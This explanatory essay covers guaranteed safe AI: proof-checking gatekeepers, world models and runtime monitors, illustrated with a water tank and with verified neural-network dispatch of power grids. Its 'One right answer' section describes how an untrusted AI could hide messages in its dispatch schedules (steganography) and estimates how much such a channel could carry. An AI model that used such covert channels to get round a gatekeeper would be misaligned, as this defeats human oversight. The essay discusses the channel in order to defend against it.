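# Restricting provable-safety AI to domains with trustworthy models, such as power grids and logistics

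## The proposal to seek guarantees only where the models are good

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of designs in which an AI system's output takes effect only if a mathematical proof shows that it meets a safety requirement. The proof is about a mathematical description of the world, so it is only as reliable as that description. The idea grew out of formal verification, the branch of computer science in which engineers prove properties of programs and circuits rather than testing them on examples. The name comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark.

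They object that current testing finds faults but puts no limit on the faults it misses. They note that testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They would like AI to become safer in the way bridges did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had gone further and argued that only proof can guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks.

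Critics doubt that anyone can describe the world well enough to prove AI safe in most of its uses. One reply is to seek proofs only where engineers already have models they trust, as in power grids and supply chains.

### A pump, a tank and a proof

In Dalrymple and colleagues' design, every such system has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system and its surroundings behave. The *safety specification* defines precisely which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* looks for a proof that the system, or one of its outputs, meets the specification relative to the world model.

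Take a water tank above a small town, with an AI system in charge of the pump that fills it. The tank is imaginary and so are its numbers. Time runs in steps of ten minutes. During a step the pump raises the level by u metres, where the AI chooses u between 0 and 0.6, and the town draws the level down by d metres. If h is the level at the start of the step, the world model is one line:

next level = h + u − d, where d may be anything from 0.1 to 0.5

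The safety specification is even shorter. The water level must stay between 2 metres, below which the fire hydrants fail, and 9 metres, above which the tank overflows.

One night, when electricity is cheap and the level is 8.7 metres, the AI proposes to pump at 0.5. If the town draws only 0.1, the level will reach 9.1 and water will overflow. The command therefore can't be proven safe, and the pump never receives it. The AI then proposes 0.3. The level must now end between 8.7 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 8.5 and 8.7 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 8.9, which is within the limits. Those two sums are the *certificate*, evidence that a simple trusted program called the *gatekeeper* can check. The gatekeeper lets only proven commands through to the pump.

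Anyone could find this proof by hand. For a national grid, finding a proof may take a great deal of AI and computing, but Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. People can therefore use an AI system that they neither understand nor trust. In this example, it doesn't matter how the AI arrived at 0.3 if the sums come out right.

Real specifications usually contain probabilities. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis behind a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes the typical certificate as a conditional bound. If condition A holds of the system at time t₀, the probability of B at a later time t₁ lies within a stated range. Where B is a harm, the bound is a ceiling:

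P(B at t₁ | A at t₀) ≤ p

For the tank, the guarantee might be that if the level is between 3 and 8 metres at midnight, the chance of an overflow before six is at most one in a million.

### True but vague

Most of the safety in this example comes from the range for d. Nobody knows how much water the town will use in the next ten minutes, so the world model uses a range wide enough to include every amount that might occur. Researchers in formal methods call such a model a *sound overapproximation*. Let F(x) be the set of states that the real system can reach from state x in one step, and M(x) the set that the model allows. The model is sound if F(x) lies inside M(x) for every state x. A proof that every state in M(x) is safe then shows that every state in F(x) is safe too, even if nobody knows which state will come next.

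A model can be exact and still be wrong. If an engineer replaces the range for the town's water consumption with its average, 0.3, the model predicts that pumping at 0.5 from 8.7 metres leads to exactly 8.9. The proof that the tank won't overflow is then valid, but the tank still overflows on a quiet night, when the town uses less water than average.

Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, makes the same point using temperature. A model that only places the temperature below 50 can be accurate without giving an exact value. Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, adds that such a model does not need complete data on the starting state either. This approach can also account for people, to some extent. Dalrymple and colleagues propose representing human behaviour as a set of possibilities, all of which the verifier must cover, as in the example of the townspeople and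 their taps.

A vague model reduces performance, because the AI must stay provably safe across the whole range of demand the model allows. Engineers call this loss the cost of conservatism. Because the town might draw as little as 0.1 metres, the current level plus the water pumped in can be at most 9.1 metres, so at average demand the tank ends the step at 8.8 metres. If the operator knew that demand would be 0.3, the AI could fill it to 9.0. Twenty centimetres of cheap water is a small loss, but the loss grows as the range of possible demand widens. A command is safe only if h + u − d_max ≥ 2 and h + u − d_min ≤ 9, and both can hold only when d_max − d_min is 7 metres or less. A model with a wider range is still sound, but no command can pass the safety check.

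Ammann gives the example of guaranteeing that a virus cannot infect people. She would check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, and treat as dangerous any viral protein that might let the virus enter a cell. She grants that this rule would also exclude some helpful gene therapies.

Better prediction does not by itself make a model sound. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observes that the world models AI systems now learn from data are good at anticipating likely futures but often leave out operating assumptions, bounds on uncertainty and causal dependencies. Such a model may capture the correlation between poor visibility and collisions, but a safety engineer has to know how the risk changes when visibility drops and the sensors degrade together. In the notation above, the learned model provides a likely member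 of F(x) but does not provide M(x).

### The monitor and the fallback

No proof can show that d really stays between 0.1 and 0.5, because that depends on the town, which could change. Advocates therefore add two safeguards that engineers in other fields already use.

A *runtime monitor* compares what happens with what the world model allows. If the level falls by 0.9 metres during a step when the pump was off, d has left its range, perhaps because a main has burst. Every certificate that relied on that range is now void, and the *backup controller* takes over. This is a simple, trusted program that gives up performance for reliability.

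The backup also makes safety easier to prove. In an arrangement that engineers call black-box simplex, as Ammann describes it, nobody has to prove that the advanced controller will always be safe. The gatekeeper only has to check repeatedly that the system will still be in a state from which the backup can recover it. Suppose the pump obeys each command one step late. The level is 8.4 metres, the pump is running at 0.5 for the current step, and the AI asks for 0.6 in the next. After two steps the level would be between 8.5 and 9.3 metres, which is too high, so the gatekeeper sends the backup's command instead and the pump stops. The level then ends between 7.9 and 8.7 metres. The check only needs to look twenty minutes ahead because the engineers have shown in advance that the backup (off above 5.5 metres, full power below) keeps the level within limits from any state that the gatekeeper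 lets through.

Short horizons help with a second problem, the chance that the world model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε in any one step, a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand and each step lasts ten minutes, this lower bound is 98.6% over a day (144 steps) but only about 0.5% over a year (52,560 steps), which is too low to be useful. Renewing the guarantee every morning does not change the bound for the year, but it gives the operator 365 chances to notice that the model has drifted.

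These safeguards can fail when a main bursts. If the town and the leak together draw 0.9 a step, pumping at the full rate of 0.6 cannot maintain the level, and the backup fails too because its proof assumed the same range for d. A backup has to rely on weaker assumptions than the system it replaces. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for this in their example of a self-driving car, which cannot simply switch off in traffic. For the tank, a valve that isolates the broken main might be enough. The monitor must also raise the alarm while there is still time to act, which is a few hours for the tank and much less for many machines.

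### Dickson's objection

Andrew Dickson published a critique in 2024 that Ammann considers one of the two most substantive. Dickson starts from the premise that mathematical proofs work on systems of symbols, not on the world itself, so anything proved will be true of "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world, as Ammann quotes him.

Dickson's main example is NASA's Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check the design of its landing computer exhaustively. The check guaranteed that bugs in that design would not bring the computer down, but it did not cover the physical process of landing, or a short circuit or defective transistor in the same computer. Dickson adds that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so even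 flawless code would leave about four fifths of it.

Dickson also argues that a proof about the world needs both data on its initial state and laws for how it changes, and that nobody has either in enough detail for threats that act through human bodies and minds. He thinks AI is more likely to help with proving than with modelling and specification, which he sees as the harder tasks.

The lander is good evidence about current practice but weaker evidence about what is possible, because nobody at the laboratory tried to verify the descent. Ammann concedes that a guarantee is always about a model, but answers that if the model is sound, the guarantee also holds for the real system. She also disputes Dickson's view that most advocates are promising failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that the specification may itself contain probabilities of harm, and that the aim is a quantifiable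 failure rate. Ammann separates three kinds of result. The first is a yes or no answer, such as whether two subsystems ever run at the same time. The second is a firm bound, such as a chance of at most 1% that a component gets hotter than 15°C. The third and weakest is a calculation that would converge on a correct bound if it ran for ever, but whose present estimate may still be inaccurate.

Dickson's reading fits Tegmark and Omohundro, who want AI to "provably satisfy human-specified requirements", better than it fits the 2024 paper. But his first point still holds after the correction about probabilities. Someone has to vouch for the range, and errors in the model can make even a firm bound of 1% wrong. A water engineer with ten years of meter readings can vouch for the range in the tank example. But when the question is whether a paragraph of text will mislead its readers, no one can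 name a set M(x) wide enough to be sound and narrow enough to let any paragraph through.

### Choosing the ground

Ammann writes that the approach is best suited to domains "that we have a solid scientific understanding of" and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate. Her examples of a good fit are management and control problems in electrical grids, supply chains, and research and development. Chatbots are a bad fit because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Problems that depend on what particular individuals do are also a bad fit, unless individual choices average out over large numbers. For example, a town's evening demand is much more predictable than when one household will run a bath.

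This proposal is narrower than the paper she helped to write, in which Dalrymple and colleagues work through eight examples. Code translation and data centre management would pass her test easily enough, but the list also includes a household robot that looks after people, an agent that diagnoses disease using a model of the human body, and one that designs interventions to stabilise the climate. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that specifications get harder to write as settings become more open, but they still present all eight as problems for the same method. A reader who took that list as the proposal would find Dickson's scepticism reasonable.

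A proposal can also keep the same domain and narrow what has to be proved. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, criticised the idea that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove their products safe for humans. He estimated that such proofs would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro replied in a comment under Ammann's post that he and Tegmark had meant something narrower. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. The proof would then concern the engineering of a machine, where models are better than the poor ones available in biology. It would not cover the board's judgement about which sequences are harmless.

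Ammann argues that a method limited to narrow applications could still have wide reach, because the same general workflow can produce many applications across many fields. World models and specifications are reusable, so the work of building them can be spread across applications. AI assistants could draft the models, and human experts would audit them.

How far this goes depends on how much work each new model takes, and the evidence so far is mostly about the work of producing proofs. Tegmark, in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in one year. That is a large gain, but it is in proving, where Dickson already expected one. Ammann expects help with modelling, but says reasonable people may differ on this.

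Guarantees proved separately for two domains also may not hold when the domains interact. A proof about a power grid assumes some range of demand, and a proof about an epidemic policy assumes some set of measures. Dalrymple gives the example of a lockdown, which changes the pattern of demand on the grid. Two models that are sound separately can be wrong in combination unless someone has modelled the connection, which is why he wanted a common modelling language across domains.

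### Seven criteria for an early application

In the programme thesis, Dalrymple makes the restriction possible to apply by listing seven features that a field suited to an early demonstration would probably have. ARIA has since rebuilt the programme around two technical areas, but the list remains the clearest description of a well-modelled domain.

- (a) Scalability: the problem comes in a family of sizes, from almost trivial, through routine for existing methods, to a size that would change the field if anyone could handle it.
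- (b) Known in principle: the main difficulty is neither a missing scientific consensus nor a shortage of detailed measurements.
- (c) Predictable in principle: sensitivity to initial conditions does not swamp the forecast.
- (d) Need for high trust: lack of reliability is what keeps automation and AI out at present.
- (e) Absence of bias, or a plan to deal with it.
- (f) Large-scale relevance: mastery would bring benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year.
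- (g) An existing baseline: people already manage large instances somehow, at a cost or approximately, so that a new controller has something to beat.

A proof can mean something only if the domain meets the second and third criteria. "Known in principle" allows a system to be complicated, but people must understand how it works. Dalrymple wants the difficulty to be that "there's just a lot of moving parts", or less preferably that the computation is very inefficient. A thousand tanks joined by pipes would qualify, since the physics of water is known. The criterion also requires that operators can observe the system in enough detail, because the proof has to start from some known set of present states. A field with excellent theory fails if they cannot.

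The condition "predictable in principle" is needed because a sound model can still be too imprecise to prove anything. Where small differences grow, a sound model has to allow a wider range of outcomes at each step. If an uncertainty of one millimetre in the water level doubles each step, it exceeds a metre after ten steps. After thirteen, it is wider than the seven-metre band between empty hydrants and overflow, and no proof is possible. Frequent measurement reduces the uncertainty again, so chaos rules out long guarantees but may still allow short ones. Whether the short ones are useful depends on how quickly the backup can act.

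Dalrymple's thesis lists candidate areas that were being explored, and it does not claim that each meets all seven conditions. The list includes grid balancing, supply chains, clinical trials and telecommunications networks. It also includes weather prediction, even though weather is the standard example of sensitivity to initial conditions, and R&D planning, even though the outcome of research is by definition unknown in advance.

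The criteria are also in tension. Where the science is settled and a baseline exists, engineers have often spent decades improving that baseline, so an AI system has less room to improve on it. The scalability condition is meant to identify the problem sizes at which the older methods fail. Even a solid consensus can omit the event that matters, but none of the seven criteria measures how often a field's accepted model has turned out to be wrong.

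### Feasible in one place, important in another

Hatfield-Dodds objected to the restriction itself in a comment under Ammann's post. He wrote that advocates limit the approach to well-understood closed domains without natural language when they discuss its feasibility, but argue for its importance by saying that the world needs rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI. He acknowledged that the two claims often come from different people.

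Ammann's own argument partly supports this. She aims the method at AI systems so capable that talking to them directly may be unsafe, because they might model and exploit human psychology. She also says the method will not produce safe chatbots. These claims are consistent if people reach the dangerous system only through a gatekeeper that passes on proven answers to formal problems. But then all other uses of general-purpose AI, such as writing, advice and conversation, must either stop or continue without a proof. A commenter on the post asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain, and nobody in the exchange offered a number.

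The post already contained a partial answer. Ammann says she is not offering a general solution and asks for an "anytime" portfolio, which includes guaranteed safe AI. Research on weak methods that need few resources would run in parallel with research on strong ones that need many, so that the best technique developed so far is ready whenever a dangerous capability arrives. She also argues that work in the feasible domains would reduce the important danger, because verified software and hard-to-attack power and water systems would leave a rogue AI or a human attacker fewer ways to cause havoc.

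Seeking guarantees only where the models are good is a coherent position, and more modest than claiming that provable safety is the only path. Securing a grid this way blocks one kind of attack but does not stop an AI system that works through persuasion. Making this work one part of a portfolio doesn't settle the disagreement either, because Hatfield-Dodds also favours a portfolio. His doubts are about what this part can deliver. In the talk he said that a world model only shifts the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality, and that he would rather people studied the threats directly. In the comment under Ammann's post he called it "risible" to claim that anyone can build overapproximations that are both sound and informative. He added that runtime monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

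The last remark is the easiest to answer. The tank's level is guaranteed to stay within its limits only if d stays in its range, and the monitor checks whether d does. The word "guaranteed" does tend to hide that condition. The doubt about overapproximations is harder to answer, and no general argument will remove it, because it concerns what engineers can build. Hatfield-Dodds called the work vaporware and said he would love to see a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this criticism unfair to a proposal less than a year old, which was a reasonable defence at the start of 2025.

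## Dispatching a power grid with a verified neural network

Every few minutes, a grid operator decides how much power each generator should produce, which engineers call *dispatch*. The lines between generators and customers can carry only so much power, so the operator often can't rely on the cheapest generators alone and has to run a more expensive one in a better location. Finding the cheapest dispatch that the network can carry is the *optimal power flow* problem. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) defines it more generally as seeking an operating plan that minimises an objective such as cost, subject to the constraints of the network and its equipment. Each generator must stay between its minimum and maximum output. The voltage at each *bus*, a junction where lines, generators and customers meet, must stay within a narrow band. No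 line may carry more than its rating.

Power grid dispatch is, in theory, close to an ideal case for guaranteed safe AI. The laws of electric circuits are well established, test grids range from a handful of buses to thousands, and operators already have solvers that a new method must beat. When ARIA invited proposals for pilot projects in 2024, Dalrymple listed energy systems first among the candidate areas, beginning with real-time dispatch.

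### Three buses and a weak line

A grid small enough to solve by hand, with invented numbers, shows what a proof about dispatch covers. Three equal lines join three buses in a triangle. A generator at bus 1 produces power at £20 per megawatt-hour (MWh), one at bus 2 produces it at £50, and all the customers are at bus 3. The line from bus 1 to bus 3 can carry 80 megawatts (MW), and the other two have spare capacity.

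Electricity takes every available path at once, and more of it takes the paths with less *reactance*, which is a line's opposition to alternating current. The direct path from bus 1 to bus 3 is one line long and the detour through bus 2 is two, so two thirds of the power from bus 1 goes directly. By the same reasoning, one third of the power from bus 2 reaches the customers by way of bus 1. If g1 and g2 are the two outputs, the weak line carries two thirds of g1 plus one third of g2. Since g1 and g2 add up to the load, that simplifies to:

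flow on line 1–3 = (load + g1) / 3

At a load of 150 MW, the cheap generator can produce 90 MW before the line reaches its limit of 80 MW. The expensive generator supplies the other 60 MW, and the total cost is £4,800 an hour. If the load then rises to 160 MW while the cheap generator stays at 90 MW, the flow on the line rises to about 83.3 MW, which is 3.3 MW over the limit.

An operator who knows only that the load will be between 140 and 160 MW can fix g1 at 80. The flow is greatest at the top of the range, where it is exactly 80 MW, so that one calculation proves the dispatch safe for every load in the range. But this dispatch costs 15% more than the optimum at 140 MW (£4,600 against £4,000) and about 6% more at 150 MW, where it costs £5,100. At 160 MW it costs the same as the optimum.

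The proof assumes that the three lines are equal. If line 1–3 has 10% less reactance than the model assumes, it carries more of the power, and the 3 in the formula becomes 2.9. At 160 MW the flow is then 82.8 MW. The arithmetic in the certificate is still correct, but it doesn't describe this grid. A runtime monitor on the line would detect the error.

Engineers who are unsure of the reactance can put a range for it into the model. To stay safe with the lower value, they have to limit g1 to 72 MW, which raises the cost at 150 MW to £5,340, 11% above the optimum. Better measurement would save some of that money. Dalrymple lists keeping network models up to date, for example as households install solar panels, as a separate energy problem. Outdated models have contributed to real blackouts.

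### Why anyone would use a neural network

The triangle is easy because its formula is linear and ignores voltage and losses. The full problem, AC optimal power flow, includes both, and its equations multiply voltages together. It may therefore have many solutions that are each better than any similar one, and finding the best one overall is hard. Operators also need to solve it more often than they used to, because wind and solar output changes quickly and they want to know in advance how the grid would cope with many possible conditions.

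Engineers can solve the dispatch problem for tens of thousands of demand patterns with an ordinary solver, then train a neural network to predict the solution from the demand. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* that such a network can evaluate thousands of operating points in the time a conventional solver needs for one. However, low average error on the examples does not guarantee low error on the demand patterns in between, so a network that is almost always right may still choose a dispatch that overloads a line when demand is unusual.

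### Proving the worst case

Verification replaces the sample with the whole range. It asks for the largest violation that any demand pattern within stated limits could cause.

The three-bus grid can show how this works if a network with a single neuron does the dispatching. The neuron computes r = max(0, z), where z = load − 150. Engineers call this function a ReLU: it passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The network then sets g1 = 90 − r. The cheap generator runs at 90 MW until the load reaches 150, then gives up one megawatt for each further megawatt of load. For loads from 140 to 160 MW, z lies between −10 and 10, and the flow on the weak line is:

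flow = (240 + z − r) / 3

A crude check takes the highest z and the lowest r separately. That gives 250/3, or 83.3 MW, which is over the limit. But z can't be 10 when r is 0, so this is a false alarm.

The exact method writes the neuron as a set of linear constraints with a switch b that is either 0 or 1:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ 10b, r ≤ z + 10(1 − b)

With b = 0, the constraints force r to be 0 and z to be at most 0, so the flow is at most 80 MW. With b = 1, they force r to equal z, and the flow is exactly 80 MW. Both cases are safe, which completes the proof. This kind of problem is a mixed-integer linear program, for which good commercial solvers exist. However, each neuron whose sign can vary adds a switch, and n switches have 2ⁿ settings. Solvers can rule out most settings without trying each one, but Giraud and colleagues report that the method scales poorly and that the products in the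 AC equations often make it intractable.

Newer verifiers avoid the switches by drawing straight lines around each neuron. For any slope α between 0 and 1, r is at least αz, whatever the sign of z. Putting this into the formula gives:

flow ≤ (240 + (1 − α)z) / 3

With α = 0, the bound is again 83.3 MW and the verifier returns "unknown", but with α = 1 it is 80 MW and the proof succeeds. CROWN, which gives this family of verifiers its name, picks the slopes by a quick rule and passes the bounds from layer to layer. α-CROWN searches for better slopes. In a large network even the best slopes may leave the bound too loose, so β-CROWN also splits the problem into separate cases for z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0, since the neuron is exactly linear in each. It keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a real counterexample. GenBaB extends the splitting to other nonlinear functions, including the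 quadratic terms in power flow. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) adds constraints that the verifier infers from its own search.

Splitting always reaches an answer if given unlimited time. In practice, engineers set a time limit, and a verifier that runs out of time returns an upper bound that is valid but may be far above the true worst case.

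The one-neuron dispatcher also costs less than the fixed schedule. At 150 MW it reaches the optimum of £4,800, and at 140 MW it costs £4,300, compared with £4,600 when g1 is fixed at 80. Much of the fixed schedule's cost of conservatism came from choosing g1 before the load was known. A verified rule that responds to the load can avoid some of that cost.

### From 57 buses to 793

Giraud and colleagues applied these tools to four standard test grids, with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses. The largest has 88 generators and 503 loads. For each grid they generated 55,000 patterns of demand, with every load between 60% and 100% of its nominal value, and kept 5,000 for testing.

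They compared two designs. The *power network* predicts the output and voltage of each generator, and an ordinary power-flow solver then works out the state of the rest of the grid. The *voltage network* predicts the voltage at every bus, and simple algebra then gives all the flows. They trained each design in two ways. Ordinary training penalised violations only on the examples. The second method added the CROWN ceiling to the training penalty, so that the network learned to have a small provable worst case. This increased the voltage network's training time on the 793-bus grid from 19.9 hours to 28.3.

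After training, they ran the full verifier with a time limit of 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the two larger ones. The figures below are the ceilings for the voltage network, without and then with the extra penalty. They are *per unit*, meaning fractions of a reference value. For voltage, that value is the normal level, so 0.35 is 35% of normal.

| Grid | Generator power over limit | Voltage outside band | Line flow over limit |
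|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 68.89 → 0.73 | 3.44 → 0.13 | 10.96 → 0.00 |
| 118 buses | 70.98 → 2.32 | 1.32 → 0.38 | 8.25 → 0.61 |
| 300 buses | 171.85 → 17.20 | 2.73 → 0.37 | 5.28 → 0.71 |
| 793 buses | 3,820 → 4.66 | 53.0 → 0.35 | 38.33 → 2.12 |

The improvement is very large, with little loss in performance. All the networks found solutions with costs within 4.2% of the conventional solver's. The voltage networks produced a full grid state 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than that solver, and the power networks 40 to 140 times faster.

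Giraud and colleagues describe this as the first complete verification of all operational constraints for large networks of this kind, meaning that they proved a ceiling for every type of violation. Only one of these ceilings is zero, the one for line flow on the smallest grid. A voltage outside its band by 35% of normal would be a serious fault on any grid, and the researchers accept that this figure might need to fall before wide use.

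The true size of the remaining violations is uncertain. On the 793-bus grid, the worst voltage violation in 5,000 tests of the improved network was 0.05, against a proven ceiling of 0.35. For line flows, the two figures were 0.08 and 2.12. The true worst case lies between the tested and proven figures. The time limits cut the verifier's search short, and it also had to cover every combination of loads in the range, including ones that no real day would produce, such as full demand at every second bus and 60% at the rest. The generator power violation, however, is known to be at least 0.76, because the improved network exceeded a limit by that much in the tests.

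Giraud and colleagues reply that an operator can clamp a generator to its limits, whereas nobody controls line flows and voltages directly. That is true, but clamping one generator affects the rest of the grid. If it produces less than the neural network planned, another generator has to produce more, which changes the line flows. The ceiling for the lines was calculated for the original plan and doesn't cover the changed flows.

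Even the result on 57 buses has a similar gap, because the voltage network doesn't reproduce the requested demand exactly. It missed the demand for active power, the part that does useful work, by an average of 1.6% per bus. The proof that no line is overloaded therefore applies to a grid state that meets slightly different demand, and the voltages will differ when the grid serves the real demand. The errors were larger on the 793-bus grid, where the improved version missed the demand at individual buses by an average of 15% for active power and 28% for reactive power, which supports the voltage. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel across the grid, but total active power was still off by 1.3%, slightly more than the 1% that Giraud and colleagues call acceptable.

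Small errors can matter a great deal here. Giraud and colleagues give the example of a line with very low reactance, where a voltage error of 0.01 per unit becomes a current error of about 50 per unit. The same sensitivity would magnify a mistake in the grid model.

The power network avoids the mismatch and produces flows that can be trusted, because its solver always balances supply and demand. With the extra penalty, its proven ceiling for generator voltage fell to 0.1 or less on all four grids, and to zero on the 118-bus one. But the verifier can't analyze an iterative solver, so it can't yet certify line flows in advance, or voltages at buses without generators. In the tests, the power network on the 300-bus grid overloaded a line by as much as 1.77. To close this gap, Giraud and colleagues plan to look for certified bounds on the solver's solution. They also plan to cover limits that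 link one moment to the next, such as how fast a generator can change its output.

### Checking the answer instead of the network

A gatekeeper only needs to check each dispatch as it arrives, and for a known load that takes a single power-flow calculation. Even with this step included, the neural networks are at least 40 times faster than solving the whole problem. If the calculation shows an overloaded line, the ordinary solver serves as the backup.

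The same arrangement is spreading among AI agents built on language models. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) identifies keeping a solver in the loop as a central design principle for agents that work on power systems. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (2026) gives good reason to do so. It tested language models on optimal power flow, warns against treating their outputs as reliable decision support yet, and expresses hope for hybrid systems with formal solvers and human oversight. Models have improved since that test in March 2026, but their exact skill matters less with a gatekeeper, because a bad proposal only wastes time.

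A check at one load is a weak guarantee because the load changes before the next dispatch. In the three-bus grid, g1 = 90 passes at 150 MW but overloads the line at 160 MW. The gatekeeper therefore needs a proof that covers the range of loads that could occur in the next few minutes. For three buses, checking the top of the range is enough. In a large AC grid, no one can identify a single worst combination of loads beforehand, so the gatekeeper again needs the bounding methods.

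A short-term forecast gives a much narrower range than 60% to 100% of nominal demand. Giraud and colleagues tested the effect of narrowing the range. For the power networks, almost all the certified ceilings on violations fell to near zero, at most 5% of their original values. For the voltage networks, large ceilings remained even for very small ranges, because the bounds on the AC equations stay loose. Short-term forecasts therefore help most where the proof covers only the generators.

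Any such proof also applies only to a steady state. Power-flow calculations give the voltages and flows once the grid has settled, and as *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* points out, they can't establish that the grid will remain stable after a disturbance. If a large generator trips, the grid has to stay stable for the next few seconds before it reaches a new steady state, and proving that it will takes a different model and a different proof. Dalrymple lists stabilising the grid's phase as a problem "beyond flow matching". The certificates for the neural networks are narrower still. They take the wiring of the grid as given and vary only the demand, so they don't cover the loss of a line, which changes the equations.

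### One right answer

An untrusted AI system can still have some influence when its dispatch schedule passes every safety check. If many schedules would pass, the system could choose one that favours certain plants or hides a message in the numbers, a technique known as steganography.

Ammann would require the system to prove both that its solution is correct and that it is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline to answer, so each request conveys at most one bit of information. The three-bus problem has only one correct solution when the load is exactly 150 MW. The cheapest safe dispatch is g1 = 90 and g2 = 60, and any other dispatch either costs more or overloads the line.

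Real grids often contain several similar generators, which weakens the argument. Suppose bus 1 has two identical units at £20, each able to produce 90 MW. Any split between them costs the same, and in whole megawatts there are 91 splits, or about 6.5 bits of choice. A system that dispatches every five minutes could send roughly 1,900 bits a day, enough for a message of over 200 characters. If the answer were unique, the limit would be 288 bits a day, one for each decision to answer or decline.

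A tie-breaking rule, such as running the first unit before the second, restores uniqueness when the costs are exactly equal. Near-ties are harder to handle. If the second unit costs £20.01, the best schedule is unique again, but moving all 90 MW to the more expensive unit adds only 90 pence to a bill of £4,800. A gatekeeper that accepts any schedule within 0.1% of the optimum would accept every split. To exclude the worse splits, it must prove the optimum almost to the penny, and proving that a solution is the best overall is hard for the full AC problem. Forecasts of cost and demand aren't that accurate either, so the unique answer may depend on differences smaller than the forecast error.

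Ammann allows a weaker version, in which the gatekeeper caps the information in the choice rather than requiring the choice to be unique. Coarse rounding would help. Moving output in blocks of 10 MW reduces the 91 splits to ten, or 3.3 bits, though it loses some efficiency. The weaker version seems more practical for a grid. The argument suits an AI system that submits schedules one at a time, but neither version helps much with a trained controller, because countless settings of a neural network's weights can satisfy the same specification.

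### What the Oxford pilot produced

ARIA funded a direct attempt to bring this approach to power grids through SAGEflex, a University of Oxford project that ran from 27 February 2025 to 26 May 2026, according to the university's *SAGEflex* page. The project dealt with small devices at the edge of the grid, such as electric vehicles, heat pumps and home batteries. Britain expects to connect millions of them in the next decade, too many for a central computer to dispatch one by one. An alternative is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each device has its own controller and the controllers learn to work together by trial and error. According to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, grid operators and the companies that manage such devices haven't adopted this method because it lacks safety guarantees.

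The SAGEflex project set out to build a graded series of test problems and a software platform, and then extend the platform to ARIA's gatekeeper workflow. The team also promised rigorous safety specifications in the University of Oxford's announcement, *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*.

*GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) presents a method for training neural networks to control home energy devices, tested with 1,000 simulated homes on a standard local network of 123 buses. Each home has one controllable device (a battery, a heat pump or a small generator) and a tiny neural network that receives only local information, such as the price, the time and the voltage at its own connection. The homes don't communicate. During training, an exact model of the AC network calculates how each device affects the voltages, and the controllers learn from these calculations.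 Training took 15 minutes on one workstation graphics card, three to five times faster than the best competing method.

The voltage on this network should stay between 0.95 and 1.05 of normal. On the day that Zhou and colleagues show in detail, controllers trained without regard to the network let the voltage go outside this band by up to 0.0362. Including the network model in training reduced the excess to 0.0095 and raised the day's operating cost from $4,452 to $4,724, or about 6%. The fixed schedule in the three-bus example at 150 MW also raised the cost by about 6%, but it came with a proof that the line would never exceed its limit, whereas the result here was a smaller violation on a simulated day. The evidence for GradMAP is a test on 31 days that the controllers hadn't seen, and guaranteed safe AI was supposed to improve on that kind of evidence.

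In the second output that PSAL Oxford lists, AI data centres stabilise the grid by changing their power consumption within moments. The controller is again trained with reinforcement learning.

ARIA hadn't asked for a certified grid controller at this stage, and neither output is one. In the call for proposals, Dalrymple asked the pilots for test problems, requirements, data or simulators, ways of evaluating controllers, and a plausible path to deployment. About ten teams were to share £5.4 million. Other parts of the programme were to produce certified tools, and the stretch goal was for an operator to be using one in practice by 2028. SAGEflex is therefore weak evidence about whether proofs can work on a real grid. It does show that a good world model is useful before anyone proves anything with it, since training with the network model cut the largest voltage excess on the example day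 by about three quarters.

### What better dispatch is worth

Dalrymple's call asked for application areas in which full success would be worth billions of pounds. Energy probably qualifies, but the figures people quote measure different things.

The largest figure is the International Energy Agency's estimate of $270 billion. Zhou and colleagues cite it as the global value of flexible devices by 2040. PSAL Oxford describes it more narrowly as the amount that smart flexibility could save on reinforcing networks up to that year. By that description, the money is saved on cables and transformers, and only part of the saving would depend on how well the devices are dispatched.

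Climate Action's *AI Emerges as Key Tool for Managing Britain's Clean-Power Transition* (2026) reports a Tony Blair Institute estimate that balancing Britain's grid could cost £8 billion a year by 2030. Better dispatch would save only a fraction of that total, with each 1% worth £80 million a year. Zhou and colleagues cut costs by about 12% compared with a simple baseline in which the batteries stood idle and the generators always ran at full power, so the figure doesn't carry over to a national operator that already optimises.

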